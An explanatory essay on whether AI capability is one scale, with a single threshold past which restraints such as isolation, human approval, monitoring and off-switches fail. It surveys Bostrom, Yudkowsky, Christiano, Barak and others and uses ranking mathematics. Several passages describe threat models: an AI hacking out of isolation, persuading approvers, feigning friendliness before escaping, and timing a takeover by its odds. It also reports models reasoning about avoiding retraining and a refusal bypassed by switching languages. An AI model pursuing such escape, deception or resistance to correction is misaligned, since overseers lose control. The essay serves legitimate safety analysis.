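# Uneven AI capabilities and the idea of a single superhuman threshold

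## What does it mean for an AI to be more capable than its overseers?

A common argument about AI safety is that people can keep an AI system in check while they are more capable than it is, but not once it overtakes them. This would be easy to apply if capability were a single quantity, like height, but it isn't obvious that it is. The best AI systems now outdo nearly everyone at some tasks, such as proving theorems, and do worse than their supervisors at others. It is hard to say whether such a system has overtaken its supervisors, and a good deal of safety planning depends on the answer.

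### Restraints, overseers and the single threshold

A restraint is anything that limits what an AI can do, whatever its goals are. Operators can isolate the system by running it on machines with no connection to any outside network, so that it can affect the world only through the people who read its output. They can require human approval, so that the system may propose a payment or a change to a company's software, but nothing happens until a person agrees. They can also monitor the system, with people or the programs they use checking what it writes and does and stepping in when something looks wrong. An off-switch lets the operators shut it down.

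None of these depends on the AI having good intentions. The other broad approach to safety is to shape the system's goals. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies current AI, leans towards this approach for very capable systems. Fortune reports that he proposed giving models something like a "maternal instinct" towards the weaker humans around them.

An AI's overseers are the people who supervise it, together with the tools and other AI systems they use to do so. The tools matter because an engineer who sorts thousands of transcripts with a second AI model will catch things that the same engineer would miss when reading logs by eye. The supervised system has to get past the engineer and the model together. The capability gap is how far the AI's abilities exceed or fall short of its overseers' abilities. This gap can widen when the AI improves, and it can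 narrow without any change in the AI if the overseers get better tools.

The single-threshold claim is that restraints work below one level of AI capability and fail above it. Hinton came close to it in remarks to CNN in 2026. According to Egan's report, he said people will not be able to keep control "in the simple way of just outthinking them so they can't escape". The word "outthinking" suggests a contest that one side wins, which implies a threshold. Hinton also said that AI systems would show more and more ability to escape as they got smarter. This is a weaker claim, since the difficulty of containing them could rise steadily without a threshold. In *Superintelligence* (2016), the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly compares humans with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. If machine brains surpassed human brains in general intelligence, our fate would depend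 on the machines in the same way.

The idea also appears in company policy. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". In a post quoted in Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased and human capabilities grew. Altman therefore does not have one fixed level in mind, but "how smart" an AI is relative to people still appears to be a single amount.

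If the single-threshold claim is true, isolation, approval, monitoring and the off-switch will all stop working at the same time, and the best use of the time before then is to find a kind of safety that does not depend on restraint. If the claim is false, different restraints may fail at different times. Overseers could lose one and still rely on the others, and the first failure would serve as a warning. But a restraint could also fail early, against a system that looked unimpressive overall, while everyone was watching for its general capability to reach some threshold.

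### Superintelligence and the capability profile

People usually take the threshold to be superintelligence. In *Letter from Utopia*, an interview with Bostrom, Fitch starts from Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

The definition requires a system to outperform humans in "virtually all domains", so a chess program that beats every grandmaster is not a superintelligence, and neither is a system that beats everyone in forty domains and fails in another forty. If a system does meet the definition, it matters little which ability we compare, since almost any choice gives the same answer. The definition doesn't rank systems that fall short of it. It is also unclear how many exceptions "virtually" allows. A superintelligence could be poor at a few things, and if one of them happened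 to be deceiving a trained inspector, that weakness might matter more than its strengths elsewhere.

*Superintelligent* (Yudkowsky, 2016), a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, drops the "virtually" and requires a superintelligence to be strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in every cognitive domain. The entry grades performance in each domain separately. A subhuman system does worse than most people, and a par-human one does about as well as most. A weakly superhuman system beats all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time. A strongly superhuman one beats everybody by a significant margin, and an optimal one leaves no room for improvement. The "optimal" grade covers cases like tic-tac-toe, where even a superintelligence cannot beat a competent human because perfect play on both sides ends in a draw.

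The

 idea of "human-level" AI has the same problem. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) points out that human mental skills are diverse, so the first machine to be at least as good as a person at each of them would in practice be much better at many. One could instead call a machine human-level when it is competitive with a person overall, even if it has some talents that people lack and some gaps that they don't have. AI Impacts finds this definition hard to pin down. Companies already pay more for some machines than for an employee, so by that measure a microscope might be superhuman.

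A capability profile lists a system's level in each of several abilities without averaging them into a single score. This table gives scores from 0 to 100 for invented overseers and two invented AI systems on finding flaws in software, planning over long periods, and persuading people.

| | Finding software flaws | Long-range planning | Persuasion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
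| System A | 90 | 30 | 48 | 56 |
| System B | 58 | 55 | 55 | 56 |

Both systems average six points above their overseers, so a rule based on that average would treat them alike. But System A is far better than its overseers at finding software flaws, which makes it a serious danger to any restraint built from software, such as a barrier between it and the internet. It is worse than its overseers at planning and has no advantage in persuading one of them to approve something. System B is slightly better than its overseers at everything and does not obviously threaten any restraint.

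System B has the clearer claim to being more capable than its overseers, because it outscores them on every test, but System A is more likely to escape their controls. The average scores can't settle which system qualifies. They are tied, and the tie would disappear if the testers made the software test harder and rescaled it.

### Where the "jagged frontier" comes from

An uneven capability profile is usually called "jagged", a term that comes from an experiment on management consultants. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which was run with Boston Consulting Group. A first version of the results came out in September 2023. The experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023, so the numbers are not a guide to present systems.

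The experiment involved 758 consultants, about 7 per cent of the firm's consultants below management. Each first did a task without AI, to set a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus some instruction in prompting. Of the consultants, 385 did product development and 373 worked on a business case. The researchers had tested and adjusted both kinds of work beforehand so that the product development was within GPT-4's abilities and the business case was outside them. The firm let the results affect the consultants' bonuses.

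In the product-development half, consultants had 18 tasks to do in developing a new shoe for a neglected market, including listing ideas, dividing up the market and drafting a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more of the tasks than those without it and worked about 25 per cent faster. Human graders scored their answers about 32 per cent higher. Consultants who did badly on the baseline task gained most, but the better ones also gained.

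On the business case, by contrast, consultants did worse with AI. They had to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. A spreadsheet seemed to hold everything they needed, but details in the notes from interviews with company insiders changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5 per cent of consultants answered correctly, compared with 70.6 per cent with GPT-4 and 60 per cent with GPT-4 and the instruction, though the gap between the last two groups is statistically weak. Graders who did not know the correct answer nevertheless rated the AI-assisted recommendations, including the wrong ones, as more coherent and persuasive. This is arguably the paper's most uncomfortable finding for anyone thinking about oversight, because the AI's help worsened skilled people's judgement in their own field while making their reports read better.

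The evidence for jaggedness is thinner than the phrase's fame suggests. Only one task fell outside the frontier, and the researchers had designed it so that GPT-4 would struggle. This shows that two tasks of similar apparent difficulty can fall on opposite sides of the frontier, but not how uneven the frontier was across consulting work in general. The experiment also compared people who had the AI with people who did not, so it did not test how GPT-4 alone would perform against a consultant.

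An AI may do well on some tasks and badly on others that people find about equally hard. Jaggedness is this unevenness in a capability profile when each ability is measured against human performance. It depends as much on the comparison as on the AI, because human performance would look uneven across a set of tasks that were equally hard for the AI.

Ethan Mollick, who co-authored the experiment, later argued in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* that a system is only as functional as its worst components. In one study he cites, GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated twelve systematic reviews of medical research in two days, which would have taken people about twelve work-years, and was more accurate than the human reviewers. However, it could not email the original researchers to ask for unpublished data, so a person still had to handle the last few cases. A single weakness of this kind can limit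 the whole system, which may improve suddenly once developers fix it. Getting around a restraint also involves several tasks, so an AI's weakness at one of them could protect its overseers for years and then disappear within one model release.

The opposite approach is to put AI progress on one axis. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, Helen Toner cites a well-known chart by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner that labels GPT-2 a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary schooler and GPT-4 a smart high schooler, then continues the line straight up to an automated AI researcher. Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, thinks it more useful to ask in what order different abilities arrive, and how far apart. She allows that AI may eventually beat people at most or all things, and that those who expect the unevenness to disappear could be right. Researchers have since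 tried to measure that unevenness. Whatever happens in the long run, the order matters for restraints. If systems became expert at breaking into networks three years before they became expert at manipulating people, then for those three years overseers could still rely on human approval but not on isolating the systems.

### Three questions inside "one quantity"

People who talk about the capability gap as one quantity are usually answering three questions at once. One is the conceptual question of whether we can rank minds at all, so that for any two, either one is more intelligent or they are equal. System A and its overseers show why someone might doubt this, since each side is better at something and the table gives no way to weigh one lead against another.

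Whether AI abilities rise together is a statistical question. Even if there is no principled way to rank minds, the methods companies use to train AI might improve all abilities together, so that a score on one test would predict scores on the others. Height and weight are different traits, for example, but in growing children each predicts the other fairly well.

Whether an AI can get past its restraints depends on the restraints as well as the AI. An AI skilled at hacking may get through a network barrier, and one skilled at persuasion may win over a cautious human approver. Bostrom divided what a superintelligence could do into separate "superpowers". If each restraint is vulnerable to a different skill, an AI with uneven abilities will defeat some restraints and not others.

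The single-threshold claim requires the restraints on an AI to fail at close to the same level of capability, and a ranking of minds does not by itself show that they will. Even if all abilities rose in perfect step, isolation might fail at one level and human approval at a much higher one, so one scale would have several thresholds. A single threshold could also exist if minds could not be ranked and abilities rose unevenly. If every restraint ultimately depended on the overseers not being deceived, a certain level of skill at deception would mark where the restraints fail.

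## Did the early arguments assume a single threshold?

Short summaries of the case for AI risk tend to use a single threshold. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map hosted by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, reduces chapter 6 of Bostrom's book to one all-or-nothing premise labelled "Superpower". The premise is that a newly self-improving superintelligence has the mental and physical means to take control of any resource on Earth, including humans. The chapter itself describes six different powers, and Bostrom allows that an AI might have some and not others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the other main early author, also wrote about separate abilities with separate thresholds. Both gave reasons why the separate thresholds might matter little, but those reasons depend on how quickly one ability leads to the others and on whether people can recover from a failure.

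### Bostrom's six superpowers

The six are intelligence amplification (an AI making itself more intelligent), strategizing (reaching distant goals against opposition), social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Katja Grace of AI Impacts summarised them in *Superintelligence 8*, her 2014 guide to the chapter for an online reading group. Each would help an AI take control of the world in a different way. Technology research could give it weapons or surveillance, for example, and economic productivity would give it money. Her summary lists only social manipulation and hacking as ways to escape human control.

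Bostrom's list of superpowers gives six thresholds, none of which marks the point where a restraint fails. An AI has a superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of global civilisation. It could therefore talk three supervisors into removing a safeguard while falling far short of a superpower in social manipulation.

Bostrom thought that AIs might have very different skill profiles, but that the differences might not last. If a system can learn, he wrote, "all other intellectual abilities are within a system's indirect reach". An AI that is good at AI research and hopeless with people could use its research skill to build the social skills it lacks. In his takeover scenario, researchers make a "seed AI" that becomes more and more helpful at improving itself, until it does most of the work of improving itself. At this stage it may acquire whichever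 superpowers it still lacks. It then plans in secret, pretends to be friendly and escapes if it needs to, before acting openly.

Something like a single threshold enters Bostrom's argument here. If an AI can turn research skill into every other skill within days, its overseers will have no time to exploit its weaknesses, and the level that matters is the one at which it can improve itself. If this takes years, its weaknesses are worth knowing about. The speed depends partly on the AI's restraints. AI research requires computers for experiments, and an isolated AI would first have to get more of them by hacking or persuasion, unless its overseers had put it to work on AI research.

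Bostrom did explicitly define one threshold, the "wise singleton sustainability threshold". A set of capabilities passes it if a patient, prudent and internally coordinated agent with those capabilities, facing no opponents, could go on to take over much of the accessible universe. He thought that human intelligence already passes it, and that some skill sets strong in only a few narrow areas would too. The definition doesn't cover overseers, since it assumes there is no opposition. But it shows that a threshold need not be a point on a single scale. On a plot with hacking on one axis and persuasion on the other, a threshold for sets of abilities is a curve, and an AI can cross it by becoming a superb hacker, a superb persuader or fairly good at both.

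The comparison between humans and gorillas, by contrast, supports a single scale, because it suggests that a modest gain in general intelligence brought a huge gain in power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected, in a review that Grace quotes, that a much larger increase in brain size came before humans appeared and had no such effect. Bostrom likened a supercomputer and people to a person and a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if they were more like an elephant and a mouse. A participant in the reading group similarly suggested that general intelligence need not have been the key, because humans may have become powerful by getting better at one specific thing, passing on culture.

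### Yudkowsky's separate thresholds

Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was more explicit about separate thresholds. In *Advanced agent properties*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, he declines to define an "advanced" AI by a single condition, because there are several ways an AI could become powerful enough to worry about. He lists properties and asks which mental threshold leads to which real-world ability, and which safety problem comes with it.

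Some of his thresholds are absolute, meaning that they don't depend on how well people do the same thing. An AI passes one when it starts to choose actions by their expected consequences, and another when it has "big-picture strategic awareness" and so knows, for example, that it runs on a computer and will stop if someone switches the computer off. Other thresholds are relative to people. An AI passes one of these when people can no longer search through its options in some domain, so it does things they did not think of.

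His example is the off-switch. To resist being switched off, an AI has to know that the switch exists and that being switched off would probably set back its goals. It also has to work backwards from goals to actions across many domains, not just in one such as chess. This strategic awareness and cross-domain planning are together enough to make resistance a concern. Neither involves a comparison with people, so an AI could have both and still be much less capable than its overseers. A system that proved theorems better than any mathematician might lack both.

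When Yudkowsky wrote the entry, he thought machine-learning systems were nowhere near this point. That view is now dated. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares point out that AI models were already reasoning in 2024 about how to avoid retraining. A commenter quotes the passage under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a post defending the book.

Whether an AI that tries to resist will succeed does depend on how its abilities compare with people's. Yudkowsky likens restraints to handicap stones in the board game Go. A superhuman player might beat the best human even after giving away a two-stone advantage, and a sufficiently powerful AI might similarly talk its way out of isolation over a restricted channel. If the comparison holds, an AI only slightly better than its overseers would still fail, and overcoming different restraints would require different leads. There may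 also be a period in which overseers can see an AI try to resist and fail.

Some properties on the list depend very little on overall ability. Yudkowsky thought that an AI that could design proteins and go on to develop molecular nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules) would have potentially decisive abilities, however it performed at other tasks. He also mentioned a "behaviorist" AI with reduced ability to model human minds, a design that makes sense only if developers can hold one ability down while others rise. These differences would disappear in a general superintelligence, which would have every property on the list.

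A comment below the entry, unsigned in the archived copy, accuses Yudkowsky of sometimes wanting researchers to concentrate on extremely powerful AI and at other times saying that most of the key difficulties arise at intermediate levels, where AI is better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The commenter doubts most of his views about which tasks would be easy, and wants control methods that work across a wide range of capabilities. The complaint seems fair, because the off-switch example involves an AI at an intermediate level, while the same entry describes an AI that defeats the world's combined armed forces after a 72-hour head start with a protein synthesizer. An overseer who prepares only for the second AI has little reason to study which restraint an uneven system would defeat first.

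### When one ability is enough

People who wait for AI to reach "human level" before worrying about restraints may be waiting for the wrong event. AI Impacts had noted that a machine at least as good as people at everything would be much better at many things. *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (Grace, 2015) attributed this to skills developing at different rates. AI reaches "human level" only when its last skill does, but a restraint fails once AI is good enough at the particular skill that threatens it, which could be years earlier.

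Grace also distinguished an AI that matches a person regardless of cost from one that does so for a person's wage. The first could arrive years before the second. It would matter less economically, but an AI that is very expensive to run might still defeat a restraint, since it may need to do so only once.

Kaj Sotala built a broader account of AI risk on the idea that a few abilities could be enough to make an AI dangerous. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* starts from the usual argument that an AI could become superintelligent and that a superintelligence could take over the world. Superintelligence matters in this argument only because it is assumed to include the abilities needed for a takeover. Sotala asked about an AI with only those abilities. He called them crucial capabilities and concentrated on three that could do major damage: social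 manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare.

How good an AI must be at one of these to pose a major risk depends on the world around it. For biological attack, it depends on the state of the world's biological defences. Some situations require no unusual skill, since whoever is authorised to use a nuclear arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence. Members of Grace's reading group had argued over a milder case, an AI that only trades shares but does it far better than anyone else. One feared that it could gather trillions and give its owners dangerous power. Another replied that the world would close the stock markets before tolerating that.

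Bostrom had written of a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough for an AI to dominate the world completely. Sotala also described a major strategic advantage, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society. He counted serious global damage with ten million or more deaths as catastrophic. An AI with one crucial capability might gain a major advantage without coming near a decisive one. It might also act before it was confident of winning. For example, if two AIs are each preparing a takeover, one may act on a slim chance of success because it expects its chances to get worse if it waits.

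Developers might also remove an AI's restraints themselves, whether for profit, on ethical grounds, out of trust or out of desperation. Or they might keep it officially confined to giving advice but follow the advice every time, because it had never been wrong and nobody wanted to risk their job by ignoring it. There is no particular level of capability at which this happens, though people would presumably start deferring to a better adviser sooner.

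Sotala uses crucial capabilities to argue that an AI needs to be superhuman only in the dimensions that matter for the danger. This answers people who dismiss the worry about superintelligence because intelligence has more than one dimension, an objection popularized by the technology writer Kevin Kelly. It is a good answer, but it makes a single threshold harder to defend, because many combinations of abilities could be equally dangerous, including some that nobody has thought of.

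### The first critical try

Yudkowsky gives a different argument for a single decisive threshold in *AGI Ruin* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can learn new domains as people do, and aligning it means getting it to pursue the goals its makers intend. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but if an AI is able to kill everyone, the first failure leaves nobody to learn from it. People therefore have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", and whatever they learned from weaker systems has to carry over to the dangerous one.

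Yudkowsky's five examples of systems at a "dangerous" level of intelligence differ a good deal in what they can do, although the phrase sounds like a point on a scale.

| What the AI can do | What access it has |
|---|---|
| Build a nanosystem | People have authorised it to do so |
| Build a nanosystem, get onto the internet and pay someone to combine the ingredients | None authorised |
| Get onto the internet and build something smarter than itself on hacked machines | None authorised |
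| Treat people as machinery it can manipulate | Any two-way channel to people |
| Improve itself until it can do what the second or fourth system does | Depends on which of the two it becomes |

The system with permission to build doesn't need any skill at hacking or deception, and the manipulator might know nothing about engineering. The "dangerous level" is therefore a boundary that AIs with very different abilities can cross, like the curve on the plot of hacking and persuasion. Even if there are many ways for an AI to become able to kill everyone, some AI will be the first to do so, and if it is misaligned there will be no second attempt. The argument works whether or not intelligence is one quantity, provided that failure beyond the boundary is fatal.

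Yudkowsky needs more than this to show that experience with weaker systems will help little, and here he does rely on something like a single scale. He expects fast gains in capability to break many safety assumptions at about the same time. He also thinks that a relatively simple core structure explains why complicated minds work, so an AI that acquires it should become good at many things together. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a shorter statement of the case, begins by arguing that once people can build a general intelligence capable of science and engineering, it will probably far outperform humans immediately or very soon. If so, there will be hardly any time when an AI is strong in one area and usefully weak in another.

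Yudkowsky's evidence that problems will arrive together is mostly an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who left descendants, and for most of our history human behaviour stayed roughly in line with that. Then a burst of technology, including contraception, made behaviour diverge from it in many ways at once. Yudkowsky himself calls this "our one data point", and it is weak evidence compared with several years of observing actual AI systems.

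He writes that isolation can work only on relatively weak AGIs, because the human operators are not secure. This is close to the single-threshold claim, but his reason concerns one route out, through the people who read the AI's output. He compares them to someone in the thirteenth century who sees the design of an air conditioner and can't work out from it why the air comes out cold. An AI might likewise influence human minds by means that people would not understand even if they saw the plan. That takes a deep knowledge of human psychology, which an AI that beats everyone at mathematics won't necessarily have.

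Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who shares much of Yudkowsky's worry, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that there is only one critical try, but denies that people can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand, and accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the two claims. He finds Yudkowsky's claims about hard thresholds much less plausible than his claims about the speed of progress. He doesn't regard "smart enough to improve itself" as a crucial threshold, because he expects AI systems to do research much as people do and to get gradually better at it. If he is right, the process that would turn Bostrom's six powers into one would be slow and gradual.

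Christiano also relies on the order in which abilities arrive. Yudkowsky seems to expect that an AI capable of world-changing research will also be very good at manipulating people, in which case having AIs debate each other before human judges would be pointless. Christiano answers that even a mind with a human-like profile could become superhuman at either research or persuasion first. He thinks research is more likely to come first, since developers would train AIs mainly for it, give them tools for it and have many of them collaborate on it. Overseers could then, for a while, get superhuman research from systems whose arguments they could still judge. This is a prediction about training. The experiment with GPT-4 and consultants gives some reason for caution, because the AI's help made even wrong recommendations more persuasive.

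Christiano still thinks that humanity would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control if incredibly powerful unaligned systems were running on a server farm. He too believes that restraints fail at some level of capability, but he expects people to learn much more before AI reaches it.

### Before and After

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares restate the argument as a gap between Before and After. In the Before period, an AI is neither powerful enough to kill everyone nor capable enough to resist attempts to change its goals. In the After period, it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. An AI that could resist having its goals changed but could not kill everyone fits neither period. A passage from the book's online supplement, quoted in a comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), partly accounts for this case by treating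 resistance to alignment as a separate matter. Even this very stark version of the argument therefore has two thresholds, and retraining could stop working long before human survival was at stake.

The supplement compares AI to a co-worker, Bob, whom you are thinking of making dictator of your country. You could try him out as mock dictator of your town, but the townspeople could still beat him up, so you would learn little from his good behaviour there about what he would do with an army. Boaz Barak, who wrote the post and is an alignment researcher at OpenAI, answered that there will be many generations of Bobs. They will do an intern's work, then a manager's, and perhaps one day serve as a real mayor. He expects any failures to get bigger along the way, and says that if it all ends badly, people will have "had many shots and missed them all".

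Barak objects to the division into Before and After. He argues that an AI's skills don't line up with a person's, so they will pass human level at different times rather than at a single moment. In the discussion, he adds that takeover is not a single event either, because skills in hacking and bioweapons will probably develop at different stages, and an AI would also need the inclination to pursue its own ends covertly. One reply, apparently Yudkowsky's, is that this misses the point because methods developed while people can still learn from failures must also work once failures kill them, even if the transition is smooth.

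Both can be right. Another participant imagined an AI whose chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and which will act once it puts that chance at 23 per cent. Nothing looks wrong up to day 22, and on day 23 it attempts a takeover. Its abilities grew smoothly, and the threshold came from its rule for deciding when to act. If the company could trick the AI into overestimating its chances by five points, the AI would act on day 18 and reveal itself, but with an 18 per cent chance of succeeding.

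This example does have a single threshold, but it is a threshold on the chance of success. That chance can be written as *p* = *f*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ; *r*), where the *a*'s are the AI's abilities and *r* stands for the restraints and the overseers who run them. The function turns an uneven profile into one number, so a single value of *p* can mark where the AI acts. Systems A and B have equal averages but could have very different values of *p*, and overseers can lower *p* by strengthening a restraint. The existence of such a threshold is no reason to think that a general capability score would show where it lies. Barak doubts the example anyway, because many copies of an AI would be running at several companies, and some of them would probably be caught.

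Another example from the same discussion has two thresholds. Suppose AIs above some level X can reliably hide their aims, and takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level Y. Researchers can then study deceptive AIs only below X, but their methods have to keep working up to Y. The example places both levels on one scale for simplicity. In practice, hiding aims and seizing power require partly different skills, and if skill at hiding lagged behind, overseers would see failed attempts.

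In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review of the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier argues that the "one shot" argument needs a sudden jump in AI ability, because people will have more than one shot if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version, saying that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. He is right that a fatal mistake is just as fatal after gradual progress. But he and Soares also hold that studying present systems can't prepare anyone for the dangerous ones, and Collier is right that this is hard to establish without a jump.

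She also reads the book as claiming that beyond some level an AI's "deep capabilities" will overcome any "shallow tricks" people use to constrain it. Some of the book's own evidence doesn't depend on such a level. In 2022 companies began training chatbots, in English, to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes. In 2024 users could still get around this safeguard by asking in Portuguese. It failed because the training had a gap, and nobody thought these chatbots had surpassed their makers.

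In comments under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier calls taking over the world "a two-place function" because the outcome depends both on the AI and on how people, and the other AIs working with them, respond. No particular IQ therefore makes a system capable of it. She expects a wide range of ability in which AIs exceed human experts but still can't take over by themselves, and she isn't convinced that superhuman technical skill and superhuman long-term planning will arrive together. Lawfare's response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book similarly lists what happens before the first superhuman AI among the questions they leave unsettled. Their defenders answer Collier that an AI which tries to take over and fails provides useful information, but no experience with AIs strong enough to succeed. This is true by definition, but it doesn't settle how much people could learn from the failure.

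## Can minds be ranked on one scale of intelligence?

Collier argues that no particular IQ makes an AI capable of taking over the world, but this leaves open whether an AI has anything like an IQ. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, thinks it does not. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his website The Technium, he argued that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. If he is right, the single-threshold claim is meaningless too, because there is no level of intelligence at which an AI overtakes its overseers.

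### Kelly's ladder and Felten's ballplayer

Kelly objects to seeing intelligence as a ladder, with small animals near the bottom, a human genius higher up and AI about to pass them. He challenges anyone to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla, and says there is no scientific evidence for any such order. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns. No person could do that, though squirrels are less capable than people at most other mental tasks. A pocket calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic but can do nothing else.

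Kelly separately predicts that AIs will exceed people in many dimensions, but that "no one entity will do all we do better". He argues that engineers always face trade-offs, so a general-purpose machine can't do each job as well as a machine built for that job. This may be true, but an AI only has to do each job better than a person, and it can use specialised programs just as a person uses a calculator. Kelly ends by admitting that he could be wrong and that somebody might yet discover a universal measure of intelligence.

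Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, answered him in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. Felten thinks it is an open question whether machine intelligence will always be a bundle of separate skills. But even if it is, he says, "smarter than humans" still has a meaning. His example is playing centre field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, telling balls from strikes, and hitting accurately and hard. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at all of these, so each is a better centre fielder than he is, no matter how much running counts compared with throwing.

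The example works because Felten is so much worse than the professionals. It doesn't show how to rank two major-leaguers when one runs faster and the other throws harder. Felten accepts that people and machines have been like those two players for years, each better at some things, and like Barak he expects machines to overtake people in one dimension after another.

### Dominance

The relation between Felten and the professionals is called dominance. Suppose two minds have scores *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ and *b*₁, …, *b*ₙ on the same *n* abilities. The first dominates the second if *a*ᵢ ≥ *b*ᵢ for every ability and *a*ᵢ > *b*ᵢ for at least one. If one mind dominates a second and the second dominates a third, then the first dominates the third. But dominance is only a partial ordering. It leaves many pairs unranked, since neither mind dominates the other when each is better at something.

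Ranking those pairs as well requires weighting the score for each ability and adding up the results. This table gives invented scores out of ten for a team of overseers and two AIs.

| | Hacking | Persuasion | Planning | Equal weights | Hacking 0.6, others 0.2 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Uneven AI | 9 | 4 | 3 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| Even AI | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The uneven AI scores lower than its overseers when all the skills are weighted equally, but higher when hacking has a weight of 0.6. If persuasion and planning split the remaining weight equally, the AI scores higher once the weight on hacking exceeds 5/11, or about 0.45. We can't tell from the scores whether that weight should be above or below 0.45.

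The even AI beats the overseers under any weighting, because the weighted average of three sevens is always seven. More generally, an AI that is at least as good as its overseers at everything can't rank below them under any weighting, but if it is worse at even one thing, putting all the weight on that thing will rank it below them. This kind of dominance is also easier to test for than a higher weighted average, because each test only has to put the AI and the overseers in the right order, so nobody has to work out how many points of persuasion a point of hacking is worth.

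Better tools for the overseers can end an AI's dominance over them. If a security tool raises the overseers' hacking score from 6 to 8, the even AI no longer dominates them, although its average score is still higher.

One way to compare two agents without weighting their abilities is to count which agent is better at more of them. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), a mathematical paper, explores a version of this in which each environment the agents could face counts as a vote for whichever earns more reward there. But deciding by simple majority can fail to produce a ranking. Suppose three AIs score (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2) on hacking, persuasion and planning. The first beats the second on two of the three abilities, the second beats the third on two, and the third beats the first on two.

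The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem is not limited to majority voting. His theorem applies to any rule that uses only the order of the AIs on each of a finite list of abilities, ranks one AI above another whenever it is better at everything, and compares two AIs without regard to any third. If such a rule always ranks three or more AIs consistently, then a single ability decides every comparison between AIs that differ in it. A ranking that reflects several abilities therefore needs something more than the order on each, such as weights.

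### How much the weights matter

Rankings of AI models can depend on how much weight each test gets. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) examined a public leaderboard that scored 4,576 language models on six tests. When they picked the weights at random, the top model changed 38 per cent of the time, even though the tests overlapped so much that they behaved like roughly two independent measurements. The model that led on equal weights came 441st in mathematics. The 38 per cent figure concerns only first place, which is what headlines about the "most capable" model refer to. The ranking as a whole may still have been stable, since a very small difference can decide first place among thousands of models.

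The rule for combining the scores can matter even more than the weights. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how close AI is to the abilities of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, mathematics, vision and several kinds of memory, and gave each a weight of 10 per cent. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, scored 57 per cent. Both got zero for storing new long-term memories.

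Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objected that a plain average allows strength in one ability to make up for total failure in another. He applied a family of averages to the same ability scores *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ:

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, weak abilities count for more, and as *p* approaches negative infinity, only the weakest counts. The formula needs a special case at *p* = 0, where it becomes the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores).

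| Rule | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary average (*p* = 1) | 58% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0% |
| Average of the results from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1 | 24% |

Depending on the formula, then, GPT-5 was more than halfway to human level, a quarter of the way, or at zero. The 16 per cent figure also depends partly on an arbitrary choice. A geometric mean with a zero in it is zero, so Fourati replaced the zero for memory with one-millionth. With one-billionth, the score would have been about 8 per cent. Fourati prefers the combined figure of 24 per cent, partly because it is close to GPT-5's results on a difficult set of visual puzzles, where one version scored about 18 per cent. That is weak support, because harder or easier puzzles would have given a different percentage.

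Fourati has good reason to penalize weaknesses when asking whether an AI is as general as a person. For someone guarding an AI, it may make more sense to emphasize strengths by setting *p* above 1. As *p* rises, strong abilities count for more, until in the limit only the strongest counts. With equal weights, the uneven AI in the earlier example scores 5.9 at *p* = 2 and passes its overseers' 6 at *p* = 3, where it scores 6.5. No single value of *p* suits both a guard, who may have to worry about the AI's best ability, and an employer who wants to replace a whole job and so has to worry about its worst.

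### The search for neutral weights

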